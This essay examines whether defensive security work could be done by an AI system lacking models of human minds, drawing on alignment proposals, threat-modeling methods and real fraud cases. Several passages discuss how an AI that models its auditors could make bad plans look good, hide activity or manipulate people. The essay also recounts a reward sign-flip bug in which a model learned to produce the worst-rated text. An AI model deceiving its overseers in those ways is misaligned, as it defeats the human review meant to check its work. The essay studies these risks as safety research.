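# Whether Cyber and Physical Defense Can Be Done Without Modeling Adversaries

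## What a defense system without models of minds would be

A mind-free system is an AI system capable in science and engineering but without detailed models of human or AI minds. It could design a bridge or find the fault in a circuit, but it would have very little information about what people believe, want or overlook. Narrow programs of this kind are common, such as software that predicts how proteins fold. A general one is so far only a proposal. AI safety researchers find it attractive because a system that does not understand people should have more trouble deceiving them.

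Defense here means protecting computers, power grids, buildings and populations from deliberate harm. Much of this work is engineering, which seems to suit a system without models of minds. But the harm comes from opponents who think and react to what the defender does, so the question is whether a system can protect anything from them while knowing almost nothing about how they think.

### Where the idea comes from

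Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described an early version of the idea on Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, and called it a "behaviorist genie". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" for an AI that carries out limited tasks on its users' orders, and "sovereign" for one that pursues long-term goals on its own. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a behaviorist genie would have "great material understanding", perhaps enough to invent nanotechnology. Its designers would keep it from modeling minds in more detail than "some whitelisted class of models", in the words of Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which described people's behavior and avoided discussing what goes on inside them.

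The restriction covers models of both human and AI minds, including the system's own. It caps how detailed these models can be, so some models of people are allowed if they are too crude to be sentient or to support manipulation. A defender therefore needs to work out what the whitelist would have to contain.

Yudkowsky sketched two ways to enforce the cap. In one, the AI detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and switches to the permitted models. In the other, engineers build a system that uses algorithms they know and does not improve itself, and they shape it so that it never becomes very good at modeling people. The detector would be hard to build because it would have to catch every attempt to model a human or anything humans have partly shaped, which includes almost all the traffic on a company's network.

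Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of MIRI made the fullest case for the restriction in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). By human models they mean learned models of what people value, approve of or do, along with attempts to imitate human thinking. They asked the field to work more on approaches that avoid such models, alongside the many that use them. They did not think their arguments decisive, and they conceded that even a task as technical as transit planning reveals something about the people who set it. MIRI's *February 2019 newsletter* (2019) highlighted their practical conclusion that designers should probably decide early whether to model humans at all (a "configuration bit"), because a half-hearted human model has the dangers of a good one without its benefits. Garrabrant was still debating human models with Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, in 2021.

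A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described a way to train such a system, called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what a network computes, to check that it reasons only about those problems. Hubinger saw large benefits in problems such as protein folding but had serious reservations. A model confined to these subjects could still create other models that are not. A system that knows nothing about people also cannot help align later AI systems, so it might give the world powerful technology without making those later systems any safer.

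Current AI assistants are close to the opposite of a system without models of minds. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe how developers first train a language model to predict how documents continue, and they argue that the finished assistant can be viewed as a character the model simulates. Training a model to predict what people write rewards it for modeling people. The closest current practice to keeping models of minds out of a system is data filtering, in which developers remove documents on a topic before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models whose weights anyone can download, tested whether filtering out documents related to biological threats leaves a model durably without that knowledge.

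That study used simple rules and then machine-learning classifiers to pick out the documents to drop. The filtered models resisted heavy retraining on the missing material, though they could still use it when someone supplied it in the prompt. Biological threats are a well-defined subject, but information about how people think is spread across many kinds of text, including novels, support tickets and bug reports. A system without models of minds would probably need different training material from the start, such as the program-generated virtual worlds that Kumar and Garrabrant suggest.

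A newer proposal, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is easy to confuse with this one. It describes "Scientist AI", an intelligent system without goals. Scientist AI would still have to model people in some depth, because its designers want it to distinguish what is true from claims by people who may be lying or mistaken.

### Why leave minds out

Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a new city that wants an AI system to design its mass transit. The engineers run the system in isolation on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and each time it produces a reasonable-looking plan with metrics and supporting arguments. Whether they should go ahead, Kumar and Garrabrant argue, depends much on whether the system models humans. The engineers have only their own judgment to test with, so they learn only whether a plan looks good to them. A system that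 knows a great deal about transit and nothing about engineers has few ways to make a plan look good other than making it good. But if the system also knows what engineers find convincing and what they tend not to check, it could use that knowledge to make a bad plan look good.

The argument is about how likely a plan is to be good, given that it passed the audit. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate plans are good and every good plan passes. If one bad plan in ten also passes, then a plan that has passed is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If knowledge of the auditors raises the pass rate of bad plans to nine in ten, that probability drops to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%, barely above the 50% the engineers started with. Kumar and Garrabrant make the same point in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.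 Human modeling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgment meant to check them, which makes the audit less independent.

Leaving out human models weakens this effect but doesn't end it. Engineers who repeatedly reject a plan, adjust the system and try again are still selecting for systems whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure from a system that optimizes against a model of its auditors on every run. That seems right, but they offer no measurement of it.

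The same reasoning applies to anything the system might do that people would object to, such as hiding its activity or breaking into computers. These are much easier, they write, with a good psychological model of humans, which lets a system infer what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. A system that models people accurately already has most of what it needs to manipulate them.

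Kumar and Garrabrant argue that programming errors are worst when the resulting behavior draws on knowledge of what people want. Their toy example is an objective with its sign reversed. This error would make a puzzle-solver useless, but it would make a system that has learned human preferences pursue what people most dislike.

Seven months after Kumar and Garrabrant's post appeared, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) described a real case. During an experiment in training a language model on human ratings, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty term, and the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else while the researchers slept. OpenAI called the result "maximally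 bad output". The episode supports the mechanism Kumar and Garrabrant described, because the bug did its harm through what the model had learned about people's preferences. But the model was small and the damage was some unpleasant text, so the episode is weak evidence of how bad such an error could get.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on Arbital that the behaviorist genie was too improbable an idea to be worth thinking about while more urgent problems remained. He would be shocked if people accepted "such a massive efficacy hit" for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier, since an AI that becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble anyway.

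His doubt about safety is fair if the restriction is supposed to replace other safeguards. It is a weaker objection to Kumar and Garrabrant, who want the restriction partly because the other safeguards may contain mistakes. His point about lost usefulness is harder to answer in general, because the loss depends on the job. Defense lies somewhere between negotiation, where an AI that cannot model the other party is worthless, and turbine blade design, where the restriction makes an AI very little less useful.

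### Why defense is a natural use and a hard test

In security, a *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets someone do what a system's owner meant to prevent. An *exploit* is a working method for using that weakness, often a short program. An *attack* is an attempt to harm or misuse a particular system, with exploits or by other means. A *threat model* is a statement of what the defender wants to protect, from whom, and what the attacker can do and observe.

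Suppose a hospital's web server copies each visitor's message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the message's length. The missing check is the vulnerability. The exploit is a message written to overrun the space and make the server run the sender's commands. An attack occurs when a criminal sends that message to steal patient records. The hospital's threat model might be that the records need protection against outsiders who can send the server any message but have no password and cannot enter the building.

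An engineer can fix this flaw without thinking about the criminal, because the repaired server rejects long messages whatever the sender's motives. Much defensive work is like this, which is one reason to consider giving it to a mind-free system. Another reason is that defenders need deep access to the things they protect. A system that inspects every message and can rewrite any program on a network would be dangerous if it were also skilled at fooling the network's staff, so the restriction is more valuable here than in most jobs.

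If, as Kumar and Garrabrant say, a psychological model of humans helps an attacker infer which loopholes the defenders have overlooked, it should also help a defender find those loopholes first. Leaving the model out of a system therefore makes it worse at defense as well as attack, while attackers keep their own models. The hospital may face an *adaptive attacker*, one who studies the defense and chooses the attack accordingly. Once the server is repaired, such an attacker will target the receptionist instead.

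It may also be hard to remove knowledge of attackers while keeping knowledge of security. A commenter on *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a forum post that proposes leaving certain hazardous material out of training data, objected that a model with no cybersecurity information will write insecure code. The objection concerns security knowledge in general, and a mind-free system could keep the technical part of that knowledge. But much of what engineers know about security comes from accounts of real attacks, which tend to mix the mechanics of a break-in with the intruder's reasons and guesses, and someone would have to separate the two.

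### What a defender can know about an attacker

"Knowing the attacker" can mean quite different things, and a jeweller protecting a shop may need any of them.

A jeweller buys a lock that testers with ordinary hand tools need at least ten minutes to open, because the police arrive in eight. To choose it, the jeweller has to know what tools a burglar might carry and how much time the burglar would have. This knowledge is a *capability model*, which describes an attacker only by what it can do, observe and afford. The model leaves out the burglar's motives, and the lock would hold just as long against a machine with the same tools.

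Next, the jeweller checks the district's burglary records, finds that most break-ins happened on weekend nights, and hires a guard for those hours. The guard's schedule is based on a *behavior model*, which describes what attackers want and tend to do, such as which targets they choose and how often. The jeweller can use this model without knowing why burglars prefer weekends. Its weakness is that burglars who notice the guard can come on a Tuesday instead, and the change will take time to appear in the records.

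Finally, the jeweller puts a cheap safe with a little cash in it in the back office and hides the real one under the floor. The decoy works only if a burglar believes it is the real safe, so the jeweller has to judge where a burglar expects a safe to be, how much cash would seem plausible, and whether finding the decoy would end the search. Those judgments make up a *psychological model*, a description of how an attacker or a victim thinks, including beliefs, biases and reactions.

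A mind-free system can use capability models, which cover only an attacker's tools, time, money and access. The restriction exists to exclude psychological models. Behavior models are harder to classify. A table of burglaries by day of the week describes behavior without referring to mental states, so Yudkowsky's whitelist could presumably admit it. But a behavior model detailed enough to predict what a particular intruder will do in a new situation has probably become a model of that intruder's mind, whatever its designers call it. Nobody has said exactly how detailed a behavior model can be before the whitelist should exclude it.

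Whether defense can do without models of minds therefore depends on which kind of model the task requires. Choosing the thickness of a vault wall requires a capability model. Deciding which of a thousand warehouses to patrol tonight also requires a behavior model. Stopping a clerk from reading out a password to a plausible caller may require a psychological model, which would have to cover both the clerk and the caller.

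## The view that defense needs no model of minds

People who hold this view accept that attackers think. They claim that a good design works whatever attackers decide to do, so the defender does not need to predict their decisions. The idea is older than computers, and its clearest successes are in cryptography.

### Designing for every move

The hospital's engineers could choose a design for their web server by estimating how likely each attack is. For each design *d* they would add up

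Σ p(a) × L(d, a)

over all attacks *a*. Here L(d, a) is the loss if someone tries attack *a* against design *d*, and p(a) is the probability that someone tries it. They would then pick the design with the smallest total. The probabilities are a behavior model, and an adaptive attacker will change them after seeing the design.

Alternatively, the engineers could write down the set *A* of everything an attacker is able to do, and look for a design with

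L(d, a) = 0 for every *a* in *A*.

The probabilities are no longer needed. This is a *worst-case defense*, designed to hold against every action within a capability model. Someone still has to decide what goes into *A*, but that takes only the sort of knowledge the jeweller used to choose a lock.

Yudkowsky explained why defenders should want this in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. A server that accepts a kilobyte of input can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different messages. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them cause a fault. Random traffic at a billion messages a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the server can look for one on purpose, so the rarity of faults is little protection. The professional argues that a server with no such faults is safe however clever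 the attacker is.

### The enemy knows the system

In 1883, when armies wanted to send secret messages by telegraph, the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second, according to *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret, and users can easily change it.

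Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the same assumption in 1949. He supposed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* "that the enemy knows the system being used", which is now known as Shannon's maxim. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and also realistic in the long run, since enemies tend to find out how the system works. He compared it to the assumption in game theory that the opponent discovers your strategy.

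Shannon also argued that the assumption is weaker than it seems. If the enemy doesn't know which type of cipher the sender used, the choice of type is part of the key. With three equally likely types, hiding the choice adds only log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of secrecy.

Some ciphers are secure no matter what the enemy believes. Suppose a general must send "yes" or "no", and only the general and the receiver know the result of an earlier coin flip. If the coin came up heads, the general sends the opposite word. An eavesdropper who thought "yes" was 80% likely intercepts the word "yes". The probability that the general means "yes" is now (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), which is still 80%. The same happens with any other starting belief, so the general doesn't need to know what the eavesdropper thought. Shannon called this perfect secrecy. It holds even against an enemy with unlimited time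 and staff, but it requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

This is about as strong as the case for ignoring minds gets, but Shannon did not apply it to systems that hide the existence of a message, such as invisible ink, because he considered them "primarily a psychological problem". The jeweller's decoy safe belongs with these systems, since it stops working once the burglar knows about it. Under the maxim, the enemy is also assumed to know everything except the key, which people still have to keep secret.

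### Removing assumptions

Many programmers can imagine an attack and block it. Yudkowsky calls this "ordinary paranoia" and considers it the easier half of security. The harder half is to find the assumptions a system's safety depends on and remove as many as possible. His example is a computer that checks passwords.

An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that someone will read the password file, and puts it in a protected part of the disk. This works only if the protection has no bugs and nobody can reach the disk another way. If the programmer encrypts the file, the computer still needs the decryption key to check a password, so an attacker can look for the key too. The programmer could encrypt that key with a second one, and continue until there are seven keys hidden in seven places.

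Requiring an attacker to find seven keys instead of one adds less security than it seems to, because a single bug that lets the attacker read the whole disk exposes every key. If the attacker had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But if the chance of such a bug is one in twenty, the attacker's chance is at least one in twenty however many keys there are. The code that hides the extra keys may also contain such a bug.

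Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to store a *one-way hash* of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but infeasible to turn back into it. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the results. A thief who reads the file gets nothing that the login page will accept, so the programmer no longer has to assume that the file is unreadable. The programmer still protects the file as a second line of defense, and adds a *salt*, a random value mixed into each password before hashing. Salting stops a thief from testing one guess against every account at once.

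The programmer needs the salt largely because of how people choose passwords. Some users pick "password", and a thief who hashes common passwords will find theirs. A system designed without a model of minds could avoid this by issuing long random passwords, but the nurses may then stick them to their monitors. Kerckhoffs anticipated this problem in 1883. His third principle requires keys that people can remember without written notes, and his sixth requires a system that causes no mental strain. Defenders learned from his principles to ignore what the enemy knows, but those principles also include a rough model of the user.

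Yudkowsky also doesn't think that defenders can forget about adversaries. The professional in the MIRI dialogue calls adversarial reasoning "mandatory". It is hard to see how it could be optional, because every design rests on countless assumptions, including that the processor adds correctly, and the programmer singles out "nobody can read this file" because attackers can read files. But this is a model of attackers' capabilities, which a mind-free system may have.

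The method also takes a lot of work and can limit what a system does. In the dialogue's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the professional insists that designers must robustly build every part an attacker can reach and everything those parts interact with. She says that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, "can't do a tenth" of what the more popular Ubuntu does. A defender who can't remove every weak assumption has to choose which to remove first, and that choice may require using the probabilities again.

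### Starting from the software

Adam Shostack, who ran Microsoft's threat modeling process and later wrote a textbook on the subject, reached a similar view by watching engineers fail. In *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), on the blog Shostack + Friends, he objected to security experts' common advice to "think like an attacker" because most people don't know what matters to an attacker or how one approaches a problem. He compared the advice to telling people to think like a professional chef, when most of them could not plan a menu or cook a hundred dinners in an hour.

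Professionals also misjudge how other people think. Shostack returned to the subject in *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (2016), on Shostack + Friends, after President Obama said that tribal division in Libya was greater than his analysts had expected. Those analysts had large budgets and were studying a society that made no effort to hide. Shostack doubted that a software engineer would understand a secretive hacking unit any better.

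Shostack's (2014) textbook does include ready-made attackers, in an appendix titled *Attacker Lists*. One is a vandal in his first year of computer science who never attacks early in the morning because he is asleep, a detail that doesn't help an engineer repair a login page. Shostack warns that many projects have foundered on building such models, and he expects the lists to help mainly by letting readers "fail faster".

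Shostack would have engineers start from what they already know, which is their own software. His method consists of four questions, which Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Engineers often answer the second question with STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat whose initials form the name. Each threat violates a property the system should have. The table applies the list to a hospital's login page, using illustrative examples.

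| Threat | Property at risk | What could go wrong on a login page | A possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone logs in with a nurse's guessed password | Also require a code from the nurse's phone |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone replaces a stored hash with one of their own | Let only the login program change the file |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A nurse denies having logged in | Keep a log that users cannot edit |
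| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An error message reveals which accounts exist | Give the same message for every failed login |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone enters wrong passwords until the staff are locked out | Slow down repeated attempts instead of locking accounts |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A patient's account gains an administrator's powers | Check permissions on every request |

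To search more systematically, engineers draw a diagram of the software and go through it part by part. *Threat Modeling* (2006), a guide by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, including Shostack, assigns all six threats to each running program. It assigns spoofing and repudiation to each outside user, and tampering, disclosure and denial of service to each data store and each flow of data. A simple login page has one user, one program, one password file and two flows, which makes 2 + 6 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 17 things to check. The engineers then decide whether to fix each problem, remove the feature that causes it or accept the risk. Finally, they check that the diagram matches what they built.

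### Whether STRIDE leaves attackers out

The six categories require very little knowledge of attackers, because most of the threats are the opposites of properties a system ought to have. Hernan and colleagues also avoid the question of motive by telling engineers who can't imagine why anyone would want their data to assume that someone will. Their statement that a designer must "think like all attackers" sounds like the advice Shostack rejects, but considering all attackers at once amounts to considering every possible move, as in a worst-case defense.

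The rule for matching threats to parts of the diagram came instead from an unpublished analysis of vulnerabilities in a public catalogue and in Microsoft's own records, according to Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008). The rule covers the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates. Shostack did not claim that it applies everywhere, and he expected other organizations to extend or replace it.

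STRIDE therefore does contain knowledge from past security failures. It covers which parts of a program fail and how, without the intruders' reasoning, so a system that doesn't model minds could use it. But the list can go out of date, and somebody has to keep watching for new kinds of attack.

Shostack conceded in the 2016 post on Shostack + Friends that engineers still need to pay attention to what real attackers do, though they needn't "walk a mile in their shoes". *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, from his company Shostack + Associates, recommends "kill chains" alongside STRIDE. A kill chain is a simple behavior model that follows an intrusion through its usual steps, from delivering an exploit to acting on the intruder's objectives.

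John Kelsey, a former security consultant, defended the advice to think like an attacker in a comment under the 2008 post. He had often found major flaws just by asking a system's designer, "why can't I do X?" The designers usually knew enough to find the attacks themselves, but they had been looking for reasons their system was safe. This is one consultant's recollection, but it suggests that much of the benefit of thinking like an attacker comes from searching for failures instead of reassurance. A machine can search for failures without knowing why anyone would want the system to fail.

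Shostack's position gives this view less support when it comes to victims, because he excuses engineers from studying the attacker's mind but not the user's. In the 2008 paper, he blames *phishing*, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords, partly on designers' failure to model people effectively. He calls modeling users "tremendously challenging" but says that neglecting it demonstrably leads to important security problems.

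### Proving that an attack cannot work

Hernan and colleagues admit that their method can't prove a system secure, because parts that are safe separately may become unsafe when engineers join them. *Formal verification* aims to provide that proof. Engineers write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, and a computer checks a proof that a model of the system satisfies it. The proof covers every input the model allows, including ones nobody has thought of. Engineers have verified real software this way, including the core of the seL4 operating system.

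MIT physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro took the idea much further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want powerful AI systems to produce software and hardware along with proofs that these meet specifications set by people. A small, simple program can check such a proof, even if finding it took an AI that nobody understands or trusts. They believe this can work even against a superintelligent opponent, because no opponent can do what is mathematically impossible. The Great Refactor, a 2025 proposal to have AI rewrite important open-source code in safer programming languages, is also meant to close off attacks without predicting them.

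The plan suits a system that doesn't model minds, because proving theorems requires no knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant worried that a system might learn to make bad plans look good to its auditors. A proof checker helps with this problem because a correct checker rejects an invalid proof, however persuasive a human reader would find it. The auditors still have to read the specification and decide whether it rules out the harms they care about.

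That decision can depend on knowledge of attackers. Suppose the engineers prove that the hospital's login page admits only someone who enters the correct password. A caller then persuades a nurse to read hers out, and logs in. The proof is still valid, because the page did what the specification required. The hospital wanted to admit only the nurse, but the page can't detect who is typing. The engineers would have to know that people give away passwords before they thought to require more than a password.

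## The view that threat modeling brings knowledge of minds back

The proof about the hospital's login page didn't protect the nurse, because none of the engineers had thought of a caller who asks for passwords. People who hold the second view think defenses usually fail this way. They argue that someone has to realize an attacker might try something before a defender can block it, and that this takes knowledge of how people think. If they are right, a mind-free system must either take in that knowledge along with its threat model or protect the wrong things. Most of the work behind this view is about ordinary computer security, so applying it to mind-free AI is partly an inference.

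### Secure against whom

Calling a system secure is a bit like calling a watch waterproof, which means little until someone states a depth. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper on what security proofs are worth, list three things the word could mean:

1. The system withstands the attacks that people actually carry out over some period.
2. The system withstands all possible attacks.
3. The system withstands every attack that is feasible for an attacker with specified powers to compute and observe.

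By the first definition, the hospital's unrepaired server was secure in any month when no criminal noticed it. The second is too strict, since the possible attacks include bribing the administrator and guessing a password on the first try. Murray and van Oorschot think non-experts understand "secure" in this second sense, while many academics prefer the third. But the third definition is incomplete until someone specifies the attacker's powers. Murray and van Oorschot consider it evident that "a sound definition of security requires a specification of the adversary".

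If a threat model gets those powers wrong, a valid proof can still miss serious attacks. Khakpour, Schwarz and Dam proved in 2013 that one program running on a common type of processor cannot leak information to another through its ordinary instructions. Murray and van Oorschot point out that the proof covers what an attacker can read from the processor's memory and registers but not how long anything takes, so it applies only to attackers who cannot measure time. They also warn of a "moral hazard", because engineers struggling with a proof can make it work by giving the attacker fewer powers. On this view, deciding which powers are realistic requires knowledge of real attackers.

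### The habit of looking for abuse

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls opening an ant farm, a children's toy, and finding a card to fill in with an address so that the company could mail the ants. His friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He reacted similarly to SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought it would be a better idea to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

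Schneier believes that looking at the world as an attacker would is unnatural for most people, including engineers, who think about how to make things work. He writes that people who don't do it will "never notice most security problems". He also suspects that the habit is much harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. If so, a system could know all of computer science and still overlook most of the flaws in a hospital's network. Shostack also found that most engineers are bad at thinking like attackers, but concluded that they should start from their own software instead.

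Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, added to Schneier's argument in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. A harmless failure is something odd that an adversary can cause without doing direct damage, such as having ants sent to a stranger. Security experts dislike these failures because a clever adversary can often combine several of them into a dangerous one. In Felten's example, companies sent email from a made-up "do not reply" address at a domain they didn't own. Someone registered the domain and began receiving their misdirected mail, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

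### Guarding against the wrong opponent

Defenders who specify an adversary may choose the wrong one. The best-known evidence is *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993), a survey of how criminals defrauded cash machines. In 1992 hundreds of British customers sued their banks over "phantom withdrawals", debits they said they had not made. The customers' lawyers hired Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, as an expert. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analyzed the victims' statements and searched the literature.

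The designers of cash machines had brought in cryptographic experts from government, and with them a military idea of the enemy. They assumed that criminals would have the skills of a signals intelligence agency and concentrated on keeping customers' PINs secret. The thieves Anderson found had much simpler methods:

- A clerk in Hastings issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank left off its mailed statements anything that a cash machine had already printed on one, which let him hide the thefts. The bank didn't believe the customer, and the clerk was caught only because he confessed.
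- Two men watched people type their PINs, picked up the receipts they threw away and copied the account numbers onto blank cards.
- One type of machine paid out ten banknotes to anyone who typed a fourteen-digit test code. A bank had printed the code in its branch manual.

The 1994 revision of Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* reports that only two of the hundreds of documented failures involved the kind of skilled attack the designers had feared. The three main causes of phantom withdrawals were program bugs, theft from the mail and theft by bank staff. The proportions are uncertain because Anderson worked for one side in a lawsuit and could count only the frauds that came to light. But a senior scientist from the US National Security Agency who heard him present some of the results said that the vast majority of security failures came from implementation details.

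The banks had planned for a formidable opponent but lost money to their own clerks. Anderson concluded that the designers had worried about what could happen when they should have studied what was likely. This directly challenges worst-case defense, which tries to do without the probabilities of different attacks.

He also blamed "poor design psychology". Each cash machine needed a secret key, which banks split into two parts so that no single person would have the whole. Two officials were supposed to type in one part each, but branch managers happily gave their parts to the maintenance engineer, because they disliked standing around while he worked and many of the older ones thought typing was beneath them. The same banks divided the keys to the branch safe between the manager and the accountant, and staff followed that rule because they understood that it protected their families from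 being taken hostage.

### What tasks and data give away

Giving a mind-free system only technical material would not keep out all information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant raised this difficulty in *Thoughts on Human Models*, although they were arguing for such systems. Even a set of abstract puzzles contains some information about the people who designed it, especially if they chose the puzzles to stand for human problems. A defender's working material contains far more information about people than such puzzles do.

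Source code is one example. Anderson describes a small institution that gave every customer the same PIN because of a programming error. At another, a programmer made the system issue only three PINs because he planned to forge cards by the thousand. The two faults could look much alike in the code, but a system that compared many such programs might learn which faults tend to be profitable for the programmers who wrote them, and so begin to model dishonest programmers.

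A log of withdrawals also records what people did, and interpreting it can require assumptions about them. British banks argued that a computer security problem would scatter disputed withdrawals randomly around the country. Most of the disputed withdrawals were near the customer's home or workplace, so the banks blamed careless customers. But Anderson notes that thefts by bank staff also tended to happen in the victim's neighborhood, so the pattern fitted theft by clerks equally well. A system that analyzed the same log without assumptions about who steals and where might easily repeat the banks' mistake.

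Attack reports reveal the most about minds, since many of them are stories about people. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, profiles "Mike", a character based on a man convicted of releasing sewage in Queensland, Australia, in 2000. Mike installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a contractor, later applied for a job with the local authority and was bitter when it turned him down. He steals a computer and a radio, disables the alarms at the pumping stations and makes the pumps release sewage into parks and rivers. He wants the spills to look like malfunctions. A system that read thousands of such profiles would learn about attackers' motives, such as resentment, as well as their technical methods.

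Specifying the task poses a similar problem. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that an explicit specification usually leaves out things people care about, and that it is hard to see how a machine could turn a vague request into a correct specification without modeling people. A system told to keep intruders out of patient records could do so by locking everyone out. To rule this out, it needs some information about what people at the hospital want.

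### Which arguments require psychology

The argument from definitions requires the least knowledge of minds. Murray and van Oorschot's third definition includes an attacker's powers to compute and observe, but not beliefs or motives. The proof about the processor has a gap because its attacker has no clock, and an engineer can add one without knowing why anyone would want to use it. Engineers tempted to assume a weaker attacker can likewise correct for this by assuming more powers than they think likely. So a sound definition of security requires a capability model, which supporters of worst-case defense already accept.

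Schneier's examples are more mixed. One can see the problem with the ant farm just by asking what happens if the address on the card belongs to someone else. A program could check this for every form a company uses. SmartWater is a harder case, because the trick depends on the police believing the mark. But a designer could still describe the flaw without psychology, as a mark that the police accept as proof of ownership and that anyone can apply.

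Several readers who commented on Schneier's essay objected that good engineers study failure too. One commenter, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly consider unintelligent failures, such as a lightning strike, whereas security professionals consider failures that an intelligent opponent causes on purpose. Such an opponent can combine faults that would almost never coincide by accident. A defender therefore has to look for the worst combination, even if it is very unlikely to arise by chance, but this is still a search through possible actions.

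Felten describes two ways the companies with the made-up email address could have avoided trouble. They could have thought carefully about what mail might go there and realized that some of it was sensitive. Or they could have avoided the failure even though it looked harmless. He prefers the second approach because it always works, even for someone not clever enough to spot the danger. It also doesn't require guessing what an attacker would do, so this part of the security mindset is well suited to a system without models of minds.

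Mead reports some experimental evidence on whether imagining an attacker helps. In the study, more than 250 people, from novices to professionals, looked for threats to a drone and to an aircraft maintenance app. Some teams used STRIDE. Others used Persona non Grata, in which they first invented attackers and then worked out what those attackers would do. A third group brainstormed with "Security Cards", which cover attackers' motives, resources and methods as well as the harm to people.

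The teams that invented attackers were the most consistent but had the narrowest focus. Security Cards turned up the most types of threat, though its results varied widely between teams, as did STRIDE's. No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. The cards' success is some evidence that thinking about motives helps, but the cards also prompted people to think about much else, so it is hard to know which prompts helped. The study also measured what people notice, and a machine that can reliably check every part of a design may need less prompting.

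Anderson's survey is the strongest evidence for this view, but many of his cases require only a better capability model. The banks had considered attackers with a government's mathematical skill but overlooked attackers who could pick up a receipt. A list of capabilities that included "can issue a card" and "can watch a customer type" would have covered the clerk in Hastings and the two men with the blank cards, without requiring anyone to understand why the clerk stole.

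Deciding what to fix first can depend on a model of how attackers behave. For example, one estimate that Anderson cites attributes 30% of British payment card losses to theft from the mail, which is a good reason to spend money on safer delivery before better encryption. Such models can go out of date quickly. In many countries, organized criminals ignored cash machines for years, and losses rose dramatically when they took an interest.

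Psychology is hardest to avoid in the case of the split keys. To predict that managers would give away their parts, a designer had to know something about boredom and pride, and Anderson's suggested remedy, a device that looks like an ordinary key, relies on how people treat keys. A designer could instead assume that every manager will hand over the secret, but then splitting the key adds no protection, and the bank needs a machine that doesn't require trusting any employee. Defenders can often replace knowledge of people with worst-case assumptions in this way, but the resulting system is more expensive or less convenient. In this example, the missing knowledge was also about the bank's own staff, whom the designers could have asked.

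The amount of information that leaks through data matters because Yudkowsky's proposal caps how detailed a model of people may be. A system could learn a little about programmers from their code and stay within the limit. Thousands of attack reports might push it past the limit, but an editor could remove much of the psychology first. Mike's profile would still show, without his job application and bitterness, that someone with a stolen radio can command the pumps, and an engineer could respond by making the pumps reject unauthenticated commands.

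Mike's wish to make the spills look like malfunctions is harder to cut, because operators who don't know about it may replace working pumps for weeks before suspecting an attack. The editor could rewrite it as a capability, stating that an attacker can produce the same readings as a broken pump, but would have to understand Mike's plan to know that this sentence belongs in the threat model. Kumar and Garrabrant expected that useful tasks would have to be translated in this way into well-specified ones that don't depend on knowledge of people. They thought either humans alone or systems that don't model humans would do the translating.

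## The view that people can supply the threat model and the system the engineering

An engineer given only the edited sentence, that an attacker can imitate a broken pump's readings, could start work without knowing that Mike existed. People who hold the third view would organize defense in general this way, with humans who understand attackers and victims writing down what a design must withstand and a mind-free system producing the design.

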